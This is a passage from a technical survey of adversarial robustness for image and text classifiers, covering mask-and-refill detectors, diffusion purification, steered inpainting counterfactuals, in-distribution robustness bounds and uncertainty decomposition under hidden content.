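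Refilling relies on this kind of fragile pattern to detect adversarial inputs. The realistic edits covered in the next section can fool a classifier without containing one.

### Adversarial examples that survive random sampling

Earlier defences relied on the same fragility. In 2017, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong proposed region classification, which adds small random changes to the whole input many times and returns the most common class. Like refilling, it judges an input by the classes assigned to its variants. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) built adversarial examples whose nearby variants are also misclassified.

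On 100 CIFAR-10 images, region classification gave the correct class for 71% of ordinary low-confidence adversarial examples but only 5% of the new ones. The average change per pixel grew from 0.82 to 1.13 on a scale of 255, so making the examples more stable required little extra distortion. On MNIST handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. The average change doubled and became visible, but the original digit was still easy to read.

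He and colleagues then measured the boundaries around each kind of input. They moved from a CIFAR-10 image in 1,000 random directions at right angles to one another, checked the class at regular steps, and recorded the distance to the first change and the new class. Ordinary low-confidence examples had a boundary very close by in most directions, usually with the original class on the other side. The boundaries around clean images were much further away, and those around the new examples fell in between.

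Nearly all random directions from the low-confidence adversarial examples lead back to the original class, so the boundary must bend around each example, leaving it in a narrow pocket of the wrong class. If the boundary were flat, only about half of all directions would lead back, because the opposite of any direction that crosses the boundary leads away from it. The narrow pocket explains why random changes of almost any kind restore the original class.

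The new examples still differed measurably from clean images. He et al. trained a small network on the sorted boundary distances and the number of different classes behind the boundaries. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, this network missed 5.3% of the new examples and wrongly flagged 8.4% of clean images. But when they trained it only on ordinary low-confidence examples, it missed 56.8% of the new ones on CIFAR-10 and 74.1% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 100 examples, and measuring the boundaries took up to 70 seconds per image.

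This casts doubt on how far Erase-and-Restore generalises. Zuo and Zeng report that a detector trained on Carlini–Wagner examples still caught 96% to 97% of DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10. But both attacks produce examples close to the decision boundary, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would catch examples built to be stable. He et al. did not test their examples against refilling, and they left open whether a better attack could also make the boundaries around its examples resemble those around clean images.

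### Stability as a measure of local geometry

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, turned the share of unchanged classes into a measure of how firmly a point sits within its class. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an input x and ask how often the class stays the same:

Pr[ C(x′) = C(x) ] ≥ γ, with x′ drawn from N(x, σ²I)

This definition is the same as that of consistency, except that it uses noise instead of completions and has no visible part. The persistence of x is the largest σ up to which the inequality always holds. Bell and colleagues mostly set γ to 0.7 and find the persistence by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

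If the boundary between two classes is flat, the earlier formula Φ(distance/σ) applies, and with γ at 0.7 the persistence is about 1.9 times the distance to the boundary. Two points at equal distances on opposite sides would therefore have the same persistence. Bell and colleagues followed a straight line from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that the network VGG16 classified as an indigo bunting, and persistence dropped abruptly where the class changed. They infer that the boundary curves in favour of the original class, which is consistent with the pockets that He and colleagues' measurements suggest.

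Averages over many images show how much depends on the network. The values are comparable only within a row:

| Network and images | Persistence, clean | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer network, weak penalty on large weights, MNIST | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Single-layer network, strong penalty, MNIST | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units, MNIST | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional network with 64 channels, MNIST | 0.81 | 0.087 |
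| AlexNet, photographs of goldfinches | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG16, photographs of goldfinches | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

Adversarial examples were much less stable than clean images in the larger networks, by a factor of 13 for VGG16, but more stable than clean images in the single-layer networks. Bell and colleagues explain that fooling the single-layer networks took such large changes that the images often ended up deep inside the wrong class. Instability is therefore a common by-product of attacks that need only a tiny change, and an input can be adversarial without it.

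Lines from test images to adversarial examples crossed the decision boundary at angles closer to 90 degrees than lines between two test images did. An attacker who wants the smallest change takes the most direct route across the boundary, whereas the difference between two natural images runs mostly along it.

As the noise around adversarial examples grew, the goldfinch's original class returned only briefly before other classes replaced it, and for some images the original class never became the most common. The disappearance of the wrong class is enough to detect an adversarial example, but correcting the answer also requires the original class to return.

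### The claim of resistance to adaptive attacks

Zuo and Zeng tested their detector against an attacker who knows how it works. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with a confidence setting of 0, checked each intermediate image against the detector, and restarted from a new random point up to 150 times. The attack found adversarial examples that passed the detector for 21 images (4.2%), 17 of them within the first 50 restarts. Similar attacks had beaten an older detector, Feature Squeezing, every time.

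Random sampling error matters little here, since the Wilson interval for 21 out of 500 is 2.8% to 6.3%. The main weakness is that the attack kept producing examples that stopped just past the boundary and selected any that happened to pass, without using the detector's response to decide how to change the image. The 4.2% therefore measures how often a fragile example passes by luck, not how often an attacker could succeed by accounting for the refilling during the search.

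Zuo and Zeng argue that the stronger kind of attack is infeasible, partly because there are so many possible masks. There are about 7.7 × 10¹⁴⁰ ways to erase 100 pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, too many to average over, but an attacker can estimate the average from a random sample. The precision of that estimate depends on how many masks are sampled, not on how many exist. With 100 random masks, an estimate of a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, whether there are a million possible masks or 10¹⁴⁰. The detector relies on the same fact when it judges an image from eleven masks.

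Zuo and Zeng also argue that Telea's algorithm isn't differentiable everywhere, so an attacker cannot compute exactly how a small change to the input affects the restored image. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that an approximation can often replace the missing gradient. Zuo and Zeng reply that nobody knew how to use this approach against a defence that is also random. That may have made their detector harder to attack, but the lack of a known method isn't evidence that the detector is robust.

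They also tested only the lowest confidence setting, arguing that higher confidence would constrain the attacker further. But higher confidence seems likely to help the attacker, because an example deeper inside the wrong class can lose more of its pattern before the class changes. Their experiment does not show how the detector would perform against an attack optimised to survive the refill.

### What later evaluations found for randomised defences

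There is more evidence for diffusion purification, a defence that also uses a generative model and randomness. It adds moderate noise to the whole image, removes it with a diffusion model, and classifies the result. It changes every pixel, so strictly there is no mask or visible part. The best-known version, DiffPure, dates from 2022.

Its reported robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under attack, has fallen with each stricter test. According to Liu and Wei, the original evaluation gave 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Two later evaluations with more suitable attacks gave about 46%. Another, which controlled the random numbers, gave 16.8%.

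Liu and Wei examined the reason with their own tests. They compared an attack that ignores the randomness, an attack that averages over several random draws, and an attack that uses exactly the random numbers with which the purifier will later run:

| Images | Ignores the randomness | Averages over draws | Knows the random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

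Each figure is the accuracy that remains under attack. Averaging helped the attacker only partly, because the best change to an image depends strongly on the random numbers. The changes computed for two different sets of random numbers had a similarity of only 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With averaging, the similarity to the ideal change rose to 0.17.

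Researchers disagree about which column is the fair one. If the defender draws new random numbers for every image, the attacker can't know them, so 23.7% doesn't predict how the system would perform in use. But the higher figures also depend on how good the attack is. Liu and Wei predict that an attack with a more accurate direction, found for example by averaging over many more samples, would lower them. They therefore treat the last column as the protection that the purifier itself provides, and attribute the difference between it and the other columns to the attacker's difficulty in finding the right direction.

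Erase-and-Restore combines randomness and a fill in the same way, so its resistance may come from the same two sources. Zuo and Zeng's experiment cannot separate their effects. The diffusion results don't necessarily apply either, because Telea's fills change an image much less.

### Masking words, refilling them and voting

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) apply the idea to text, but to correct the classifier's answer rather than flag the input. They make eleven copies of a text, mask a random 30% of the words in each, and fill the gaps with a BERT model. The classifier then runs on all eleven copies, and a vote decides the class.

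They tested three ways of combining the outputs. One averages the class probabilities. Another returns the share of votes for each class, such as 0.8 and 0.2. The third gives the winning class a score of 1 and all others 0. The attacks were TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, and DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters. For 1,000 news stories from the AG News collection, accuracy was:

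| Defence | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, up to 50 synonyms per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 37.1% | 16.5% |
| Average of probabilities | 95.6–96.3% | 68.9% | 53.5% |
| Share of votes | 95.6–95.9% | 79.2% | 69.3% |
| 1 for the winner, 0 for the rest | 95.6–95.7% | 87.8% | 84.0% |

The methods in the last two rows count the same votes, so they return the same class for any given set of completions. The gain of 9 to 15 points must therefore come from what the attacker can see. Both attacks try changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct class. They can detect a small fall when the score is a share of the votes, but not when the winning class always scores 1, because that score doesn't move until the class changes. Gietz and Kalita acknowledge that voting misleads such attacks and call for attacks better suited to it. The 87.8% therefore partly reflects the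 weakness of the search, much like the high figures for diffusion purification.

Masking the altered words explains only part of the rest. If an attack changed one word, that word would be masked in about three of the eleven copies, and in a majority of them only about 8% of the time. If it changed five words and needed them all, at least one would be masked in 83% of the copies. An attack spread over several words is therefore fragile in the same way as a pattern spread over many pixels. When an attack depends on a single word, refilling other words has to restore the correct class.

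On IMDB film reviews attacked with DeepWordBug, accuracy rose from 33.4% without a defence to 78% with the best voting method. Gietz and Kalita tested only 100 reviews, so the 95% confidence interval for the 78% figure is about 69% to 85%.

They also offer a certificate, a guarantee that no change to d words can alter the result. If all the changed words lie under the mask, the masked copies of the original and the attacked text are identical, and the classifier treats them alike. With a share m of the words masked, this happens with a probability of roughly mᵈ. Let p be the probability that a random copy of the original gets the correct class. The probability for an attacked text is then at least

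p − β · (1 − mᵈ)

where β is the probability of the correct class on those copies of the original in which at least one of the changed positions stays visible. If this bound exceeds one half, the vote is safe. Gietz and Kalita don't calculate β and use p in its place, so the result is an approximation and not a strict guarantee. With that substitution, the bound becomes p · mᵈ, which cannot exceed 0.3 for even one changed word when 30% of the words are masked. The paper nevertheless lists a typical certificate of one word at that masking rate, which does not follow from its stated condition.

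Masking can also be used without refilling. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) mask the words to which the classifier is most sensitive and leave the mask symbols in place. They also add noise inside the network, train it to handle both the masks and the noise, and combine several runs by voting. On IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler, this raised a BERT classifier's accuracy from 5.9% to 56.4%, while noise without masking raised it to 34.9%. If the vote is unclear, the method draws new masks and votes again, on the assumption that adversarial texts are less likely than clean ones to produce agreement. Examples like those of He and colleagues, which stay misclassified under small changes, would violate that assumption.

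### Purification in 2025

By 2025, there was also evidence against the usual explanation for why purification works, which is that it moves an attacked image back towards the clean one. Liu and Wei found that diffusion models move the image further away. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean image rose from about 1.1 before purification to 3.6 afterwards, and the images became less similar on a measure of visual structure.

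The purifier helped through compression, mapping slightly different versions of an image to nearly the same output when the random numbers were fixed. It shrank the radius of a neighbourhood from about 1.0 to 0.24, so an attacker's change had much less effect on the classifier. Adding more noise strengthened the compression. As the number of noise steps rose from 10 to 150, accuracy against an attacker who knew the random numbers increased from 0.1% to 35.3%.

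A masked autoencoder can do a similar job without diffusion. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, train one to rebuild clean images from attacked images with half of their content hidden. They use masks only during training. Afterward, the network receives the whole image and rewrites it in a single pass, so it doesn't produce different completions that could be checked for consistency.

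With Chen and Lu's purifier, the classifier reached 92.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 88.7% on attacked ones. The purifier also changed colours and details less than diffusion purifiers did. When they trained it on the small CIFAR-10 images and applied it to ImageNet, accuracy on attacked photographs was still 70.6%. In all these tests, the attacker targeted only the classifier and didn't know about the purifier. DiffPure scored 87.3% on CIFAR-10 in the same setting, but Liu and Wei measured only 23.7% for diffusion purification when the attacker knew both the purifier and its random numbers.

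One of Chen and Lu's results shows how lenient this setting is. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, accuracy with their purifier was 76.2% on attacked images but only 73.7% on clean ones. An attacker who took the purifier into account could always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack cannot exceed accuracy on clean images. Chen and Lu suggest that the purifier had mainly learned to turn attacked images into clean ones and handled clean images less well.

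Adversarial training trains the classifier on attacked images and uses neither a purifier nor randomness. In figures that Chen and Lu quote from earlier work, a network trained this way kept 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks aimed directly at it, with the same limit on the change per pixel. Liu and Wei's diffusion purifier matched that accuracy only when the attacker had to guess its random numbers.

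## Searching for a plausible change that flips the class

A tester can pick another class and search for a plausible fill that produces it, rather than refilling a mask at random and seeing which classes result. The result is a visual counterfactual explanation, a realistic edit of an image that changes the classifier's decision. Sobieski and colleagues restrict such edits to a mask, and they explain why with a photograph of a jay that they want a classifier to call a bulbul. An earlier method that could edit the whole picture changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so it is almost impossible to tell which change mattered. With edits restricted to a mask, changing either the head alone or the body alone leads to "bulbul".

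### Steering an inpainter towards another class

Let y be the target class. The search should return a completion that is as plausible as any other but that the classifier puts in class y. In the notation of the earlier sections, such completions have the distribution

p(m′ | v, C(v, m′) = y) = p(m′ | v) · [ C(v, m′) = y ] / q

The square bracket is 1 if the classifier assigns the completion to class y and 0 otherwise, and q is the share of ordinary completions that it assigns to class y. One could sample from this distribution by drawing ordinary completions and discarding those assigned to another class, but this would take an average of 1/q draws for each completion kept.

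Steering the inpainter avoids this waste. The bracket itself can't guide it, because a small change to the fill usually leaves the bracket at 0. Sobieski and colleagues therefore use the probability f that the classifier gives to class y, which changes gradually. In its basic form, the steering aims at a distribution proportional to

p(m′ | v) · f(v, m′)ˢ

where s sets the strength of the steering. Suppose that 99% of the fills for a goose's head get a probability of 0.01 for "swan", and the other 1% get 0.9. With s = 1, the weighting raises the share of the second kind from 1% to 48%. With s = 3, it raises the share to more than 99.9%.

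A diffusion inpainter repeatedly moves the image in the direction that makes it more plausible, which is the gradient of the log-density. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, steering adds s times the gradient of ln f to each move.

This gradient has to come from unfinished images, but the classifier learned only from clean photographs. Halfway through, the gap still contains a lot of noise. Changing that noise to follow the gradient raises the output for the target class, but may not make the picture look any more like that class. When Sobieski and colleagues tried to turn a zebra into a sorrel (a chestnut horse) this way, the fill looked unrealistic and barely resembled a horse.

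Part of their solution is the choice of inpainter, an Image-to-Image Schrödinger Bridge. This relative of diffusion models learns from pairs of masked and complete photographs. It starts with noise only inside the gap, so the classifier always has the visible part as context. They then made four changes:

1. They run the classifier on a prediction of the finished image. The prediction is the average of all clean images that could have led to the current noisy one, and the inpainter computes it at every step anyway.
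2. They smooth the gradient over successive steps, because its size fluctuated strongly.
3. They divide every gradient by the length of the first one, so that the steering starts with a step of fixed size.
4. They start partway through the process, with a mixture of noise and original content in the gap.

Each change made the results more realistic in a test on about 2,000 images. The steering also weakens towards the end, when only fine details are still changing, which makes it harder for the search to add an adversarial pattern.

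Because of the fourth change, the results are not strictly completions. At the setting of 0.6 used in the main experiments, the masked region starts as 40% original content and 60% noise, so the result depends on what the mask hid as well as on the visible part. Rescaling the gradients also means that the method no longer samples exactly from the weighted distribution above, and it is better described as a search for one plausible change that flips the class.

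Sobieski and colleagues deliberately used an inpainter trained on ImageNet, the same dataset used to train the classifier. They argue that a general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion, trained on five billion images compared with the classifier's roughly one million, could flip the class by painting details absent from the classifier's training data. Such a flip would show how the classifier reacts to unfamiliar content rather than what its ordinary decisions depend on.

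### Choosing the mask, and how often the search succeeds

To place the mask automatically, the method uses Integrated Gradients, which scores how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's output. The highest-scoring pixels are usually scattered, so the method divides the image into square cells, adds up the absolute scores in each cell, and masks the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the image. In a photograph of a squirrel, with 16-by-16-pixel cells and 5% of the image masked, all the masked cells fell on the head. Sobieski and colleagues also tried ten other scoring methods, and with each of the eleven, the search reached the target class for between 86% and 98% of the images.

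The main experiments used a ResNet-50 and three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, with about 2,000 correctly classified images per pair. The search had to turn each class of a pair into the other. These are the shares of images for which it succeeded:

| Mask | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring cells, 10% of the image | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
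| Highest-scoring cells, 20% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Highest-scoring cells, 30% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Outline of the animal, up to 40% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random shape, 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random shape, 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Earlier methods that could edit the whole picture had reached between 47% and 88% for zebras and sorrels. The new edits were also much more realistic according to the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of edited and original images. Lower scores are better, and the best score for this pair was 8.0, compared with 33.1 for the best earlier method. However, the comparison favours small masks, because a mask covering 10% of the picture leaves the other 90% unchanged.

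Even when the mask was a random shape, chosen without regard to the animal or the classifier, the search still flipped the class for about 90% of images or more. The search can evidently add evidence for the target class almost anywhere, so a flip is weak evidence that the original decision depended on the masked part.

The steering causes most of the flips, and the inpainter mainly determines how good the resulting images look. Sobieski and colleagues added the same steering to *RePaint*, the early diffusion inpainter described in the first section. This combination reached the target class for at least 99% of the images in all three pairs, but its FID for zebras and sorrels was 63.8.

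Drawing masks by hand can reveal different changes that flip the class. In one photograph, the classifier labeled a cat "tiger" when the search changed only its paws, and also when it changed only its snout. In another, turning one of two cucumbers into a zucchini was enough to change the class to "zucchini".

### How often a flip occurs and whether one exists

A success rate of 97% for a steered search doesn't mean that 97% of ordinary completions would change the class. Plain sampling estimates how often the class flips, whereas a steered search asks whether any plausible completion flips it. The answers can differ enormously when flips are rare:

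| Share of completions that flip | Chance of seeing a flip in 100 completions | Completions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.997% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 29,956 |

If one completion in 10,000 flips the class, 99 out of 100 testers who each draw 100 completions will report 100% consistency. A steered search might find the flip on its first attempt. One search by Sobieski and colleagues' method takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the inpainter, and they estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The search therefore takes about as much computation as three ordinary fills of 100 steps, while plain sampling would need 30,000 fills.

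Neither result can replace the other. In the example with the goose's head, strong steering gives "swan" more than 99.9% of the time, although only 1% of ordinary fills do. A failed search doesn't prove that no flip exists, because the gradient may have pointed in the wrong direction. Proving that requires an exact method, such as computing the sufficient reasons described earlier.

How much the frequency of flips matters depends on who or what decides the hidden content. If chance decides it, as when a passing bird blocks the view, the frequency matters. A flip rate of 1 in 10,000 is usually negligible for a single photograph, but it means about a hundred flips for a system that processes a million such photographs. If someone can choose what appears in the masked area, a single plausible flip is enough to matter, however rare it is.

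### Robustness within the data distribution

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, give a precise form to the difference between plausible and arbitrary changes. They assume a generator g that turns a list z of d independent standard Gaussian numbers into an image x = g(z). They then define two distances:

in-distribution robustness: r_in(x) = the smallest ‖g(z + r) − x‖ for which g(z + r) gets a different class from x

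unconstrained robustness: r_unc(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which x + r gets a different class from x

Any change that leads to another image from the generator is also an arbitrary change, so

r_unc(x) ≤ r_in(x)

The gap between in-distribution robustness and robustness to an attacker can be arbitrarily large. For the linear classifier whose masked pixels all became brighter or darker together, the in-distribution robustness within the mask was infinite because no plausible change there flipped the class, yet an attacker could flip it by changing each pixel by only 0.01.

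Fawzi and colleagues also prove that in-distribution robustness has a ceiling. Suppose that no class covers more than half of the images and that the generator never stretches a distance by more than a factor L. Whatever the classifier, the share of images with r_in ≤ η is then at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp( −(η/L)²/2 )

For η = 2L, this is 83%. After scaling, the typical length of an image vector is at least √(d − 1). So with d = 10,000 and L = 1, at least 83% of images can change class through a plausible change of about 2% of that length.

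The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set of Gaussian vectors has probability P, then all vectors within a distance t of that set have a combined probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(P) + t )

The same inequality helps explain why a search can find rare flips under a mask. Without steering, the inpainter of Sobieski and colleagues turns each pattern of starting noise into a single fill, so its fills are also a function of Gaussian numbers. Suppose filling a gap takes 1,000 of these numbers, and one noise pattern in 10,000 leads to "swan". Then Φ⁻¹(P) is −3.72, and at least 95% of noise patterns lie within 5.4 of one that gives "swan". Two random noise patterns are typically about 45 apart. A flip is therefore almost always much closer than another random draw, but the search still has to find the right direction in 1,000 dimensions.

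The inequality between the two distances gives no lower limit on unconstrained robustness. Fawzi and colleagues obtain one by modifying the classifier. The modified version first replaces its input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, and then returns the original classifier's answer for that image. For this version,

r_unc(x) ≥ ½ · r_in(x)

Let x be a generated image, and let r be a change that flips the modified classifier. The generated image x′ nearest to x + r must have a different class from x. It is at most ‖r‖ from x + r, because x is a generated image at that distance. So x′ is at most 2‖r‖ from x. By definition it is also at least r_in(x) from x, so ‖r‖ ≥ r_in(x)/2. This bound requires an exact search for the nearest generated image, and it doesn't apply to ordinary classifiers.

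These theorems assume a smooth generator, which real photographs may not have. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on images whose distribution they knew exactly. They rendered about half a million pictures of three-dimensional objects in 11 categories, with random camera and light settings, and trained classifiers on them. For a correctly classified picture, they used an evolutionary search to look for a nearby camera or light setting, within the permitted range, that made the classifier fail.

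When the search changed the camera position, it found a picture that a ResNet-18 misclassified near 71% of the starting pictures, with an average change of 1.83%. Changing the lights succeeded for 42% of the starting pictures, with an average change of 6.52%. For a vision transformer, the success rates were 85% for the camera and 65% for the lights.

However, the ResNet classified only 75% of random test pictures from the same distribution correctly, and the vision transformer only 58%, so it is less surprising that the search found errors nearby. Madan and colleagues also ran a simpler test that more clearly separates how often errors occur from whether one exists nearby. The two classes were random points in two separate high-dimensional cubes, and the networks classified more than 99% of new points correctly. Yet unless the training set was very large, the search found a misclassified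 point, still inside the correct cube, near almost every starting point. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training points needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. With 500 dimensions, even 10 million points were not enough.

### When the class should change

Fawzi and colleagues' ceiling applies to every way of dividing images into classes, including the correct one. If their assumptions hold, small plausible changes can also alter the true class, so a flip is not necessarily an error. If an inpainter turns a cat into a dog, the classifier should change its answer.

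| | Classifier keeps its class | Classifier changes its class |
|---|---|---|
| True class stays the same | correct | error: too sensitive |
| True class changes | error: too invariant | correct if it picks the right new class |

This table assumes that the classifier was right about the original. Consistency is the sum of the left column, so it includes both correct answers and errors. Suppose that 12 of 20 completions of a cat photograph show a cat and 8 show a dog. A perfect classifier has a consistency of 60%, but so does one that gets 16 of the 20 wrong by returning "dog" for 8 of the cats and "cat" for all the dogs. A classifier that returns "cat" for every image has a consistency of 100%, and no steered search can change its answer.

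Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, study the errors in the lower left cell. They call an input an invariance-based adversarial example if someone has deliberately changed its true class and the classifier's answer stays the same. To make such inputs from handwritten digits, they looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then copied over only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to change the digit, on average 26 of the image's 784 pixels.

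Forty people judged the results, and in 55 of 100 cases they named a different digit than before. An ordinary classifier agreed with them on 54% of these cases, while a classifier designed to resist changes to a few pixels agreed on only 38%. In a second version, which could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, people named a different digit in 21 of 100 cases. Five of the six classifiers still returned the original digit every time.

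Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that training a classifier to ignore small changes can make it miss changes that alter the true class. Their measurements support this only in part. In the first version, two of the classifiers built to resist attacks agreed with people slightly more often than the ordinary one did, and in the second, the ordinary one also missed all 21 changes. But part of the conclusion follows without comparing classifiers, because if a change of 0.3 per pixel can turn one digit into another, any classifier that keeps its answer under all changes of that size must sometimes be wrong.

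### Checking the true class of a completion

You can't tell from the size of a change whether the true class has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues show this with a photograph labelled "tennis ball" that also contains a strawberry. Removing the ball changes the picture by an L2 distance of 23.2, while adding nearly invisible noise changes it by 24.3. A tester who accepts every change below a fixed distance therefore can't accept the noise without also accepting the removal of the ball.

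Some tests are set up so that the correct label can't change. In Madan and colleagues' experiment, for example, moving the camera doesn't turn one object into another. Refilling only the background of a photograph should also keep the label the same, as long as the inpainter doesn't insert a new object there. If the mask covers the animal, refilling it may change the correct label, so someone has to look at the completions.

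Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, combined a steered search with human judgement. They altered the internal values of a GAN while it generated an image, gradually allowing larger changes until the classifier returned a wrong class chosen at random, such as "red king crab" for a Pomeranian dog. Five people voted on each image before and after the change. The vote before the change was necessary because people judged that about 53 of every 192 unaltered images did not show the intended class. Without it, a tester could have blamed the search or the classifier for the generator's failures.

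For all four classifiers in the study, the search found changes that produced the chosen wrong class for over 80% of the images. The average size of these changes depended on where in the generator they occurred. Changes in early layers affect coarse features such as shape, and changes in late layers affect texture and other fine detail. Larger values mean that the classifier was harder to fool:

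| Classifier | Coarse changes (first six layers) | Fine changes (last six layers) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, version 1 | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, version 2 | 29 | 102 |

Training against small pixel changes made the network much harder to fool with fine changes but easier to fool with coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such training makes a network ignore texture and depend more on coarse features, some of them also unreliable. The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (58% and 55%, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50), which may explain some of the difference. Either way, a plausible new fill for a whole region can still fool a network that resists small-norm attacks.

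Human checks become harder to interpret close to the decision boundary. The tool Mimicry, which Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) present in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, generates an image and takes the classifier's second choice as the target. It then mixes features of the two classes inside a GAN until the classifier gives both classes about the same probability. The researchers showed ten such images from each of five collections to about 20 people per collection and asked which classes they recognised:

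| Collection | Original class | Target class | Any class in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 42% | 28% | 94% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 19% | 6% | 71% |

For the handwritten digits, people were split almost as evenly as the classifier, so the classifier's split between the two classes was reasonable. For CIFAR-10, people recognised the original class about five times as often as the target, so a classifier split between them is probably too sensitive. The ImageNet images mostly resembled neither class. People recognised none of the ten classes in 29% of the ratings, and only a class other than the original or target in about 46%. These percentages are rough, since each collection had only ten images. Even so, if the classifier had switched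 to the target class on all ten ImageNet images, only about one rating in five would have supported calling that an error.

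## Model confidence when part of the image is hidden

Suppose a mask covers the head of a white bird on a lake, and the classifier gives "goose" a probability of 0.55 and "swan" 0.45. The low confidence may come from the missing head, and uncovering it would then settle the question. But the classifier may also be bad at telling geese from swans, or the whole photograph may be too blurred for anyone to tell. Because these causes can't be distinguished from a single probability, Vashurin and colleagues compare the output probabilities across completions and across several models.

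### Three parts of the entropy

They measure uncertainty by the entropy H of the class probabilities, calculated in the same way as the entropy of the class counts in the first section. Let q(z, θ) be the probabilities that model θ gives for completion z. Let q(θ) be their average over the completions, which is the expected prediction of that model, and let q be the average over all completions and all models. The total uncertainty H(q) then splits into three terms:

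| Term | Name in the paper | Formula | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-content term | specification uncertainty | average of H(q(θ)) − average of H(q(z, θ)) | uncover the hidden part or ask for more information |
| Remaining term | residual aleatoric uncertainty | average of H(q(z, θ)) | abstain from answering |
| Model term | epistemic uncertainty | H(q) − average of H(q(θ)) | improve the model |

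The three formulas add up to H(q), because everything else cancels. None of the terms can be negative, because the entropy of an average is never smaller than the average of the entropies.

The hidden-content term is the expected drop in a model's entropy when the mask is removed. With the mask in place, the prediction averages over every plausible content, and its entropy is H(q(θ)). Once the mask is removed, only the real content z remains, and the entropy is H(q(z, θ)). For a single photograph, the entropy can rise instead. If "goose" gets a probability of 0.99 on nine completions in ten and 0.50 on the tenth, the entropy before uncovering is 0.32 bits, and in one case in ten, uncovering raises it to a full bit.

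The derivation assumes that uncovering the image does not change the list of possible answers, and that the partly hidden version adds no information once the complete image is available. Both assumptions are reasonable for a masked photograph.

### One model and two classes

With a single model, the model term is zero and only the other two terms remain. In the following examples, the original image is classified as "goose", and "swan" is the only other class:

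| Probability of "goose" on the completions | Expected prediction | Consistency | Total | Remaining term | Hidden-content term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 on all | 0.55 | 100% | 0.99 bits | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.95 on half, 0.15 on half | 0.55 | 50% | 0.99 bits | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 0.62 on half, 0.48 on half | 0.55 | 50% | 0.99 bits | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 on half, 0.51 on half | 0.75 | 100% | 0.81 bits | 0.54 | 0.27 |

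The expected prediction is 0.55 in each of the first three rows, so it doesn't show whether uncovering the head would make the model more certain. In the first row it wouldn't, because the model is equally unsure whichever head is filled in. In the second row, uncovering the head would reduce the uncertainty by more than half on average.

Consistency separates the first row from the second but not the second from the third. It also doesn't reflect the spread in the last row, where the head determines whether the model is nearly certain or nearly guessing. If the model gave every completion a probability of 0 or 1, the remaining term would be zero, and the hidden-content term would equal the entropy of the class counts.

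Bits are hard to relate to a decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends starting from the decision to be made and the loss a mistake would cause. The formulas allow this because Vashurin and colleagues build on *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024), which defines uncertainty as expected loss and can use different loss functions. If every wrong answer counts as an equal loss, the hidden-content term becomes the expected increase in the probability of a correct answer. In the second row, that probability rises from 0.55 to (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 0.90, since the model would choose "swan" for half of the heads. The gain is 0.02 in the third row. It is zero in the first and last rows, as it is whenever all completions get the same class. These gains assume that the model's probabilities are accurate.

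### Several models

Two models can produce the same average in different ways. Suppose half the completions have a dark head and half a pale one:

| Model A, dark / pale | Model B, dark / pale | Remaining term | Hidden-content term | Model term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.15 | 0.95 / 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0 |
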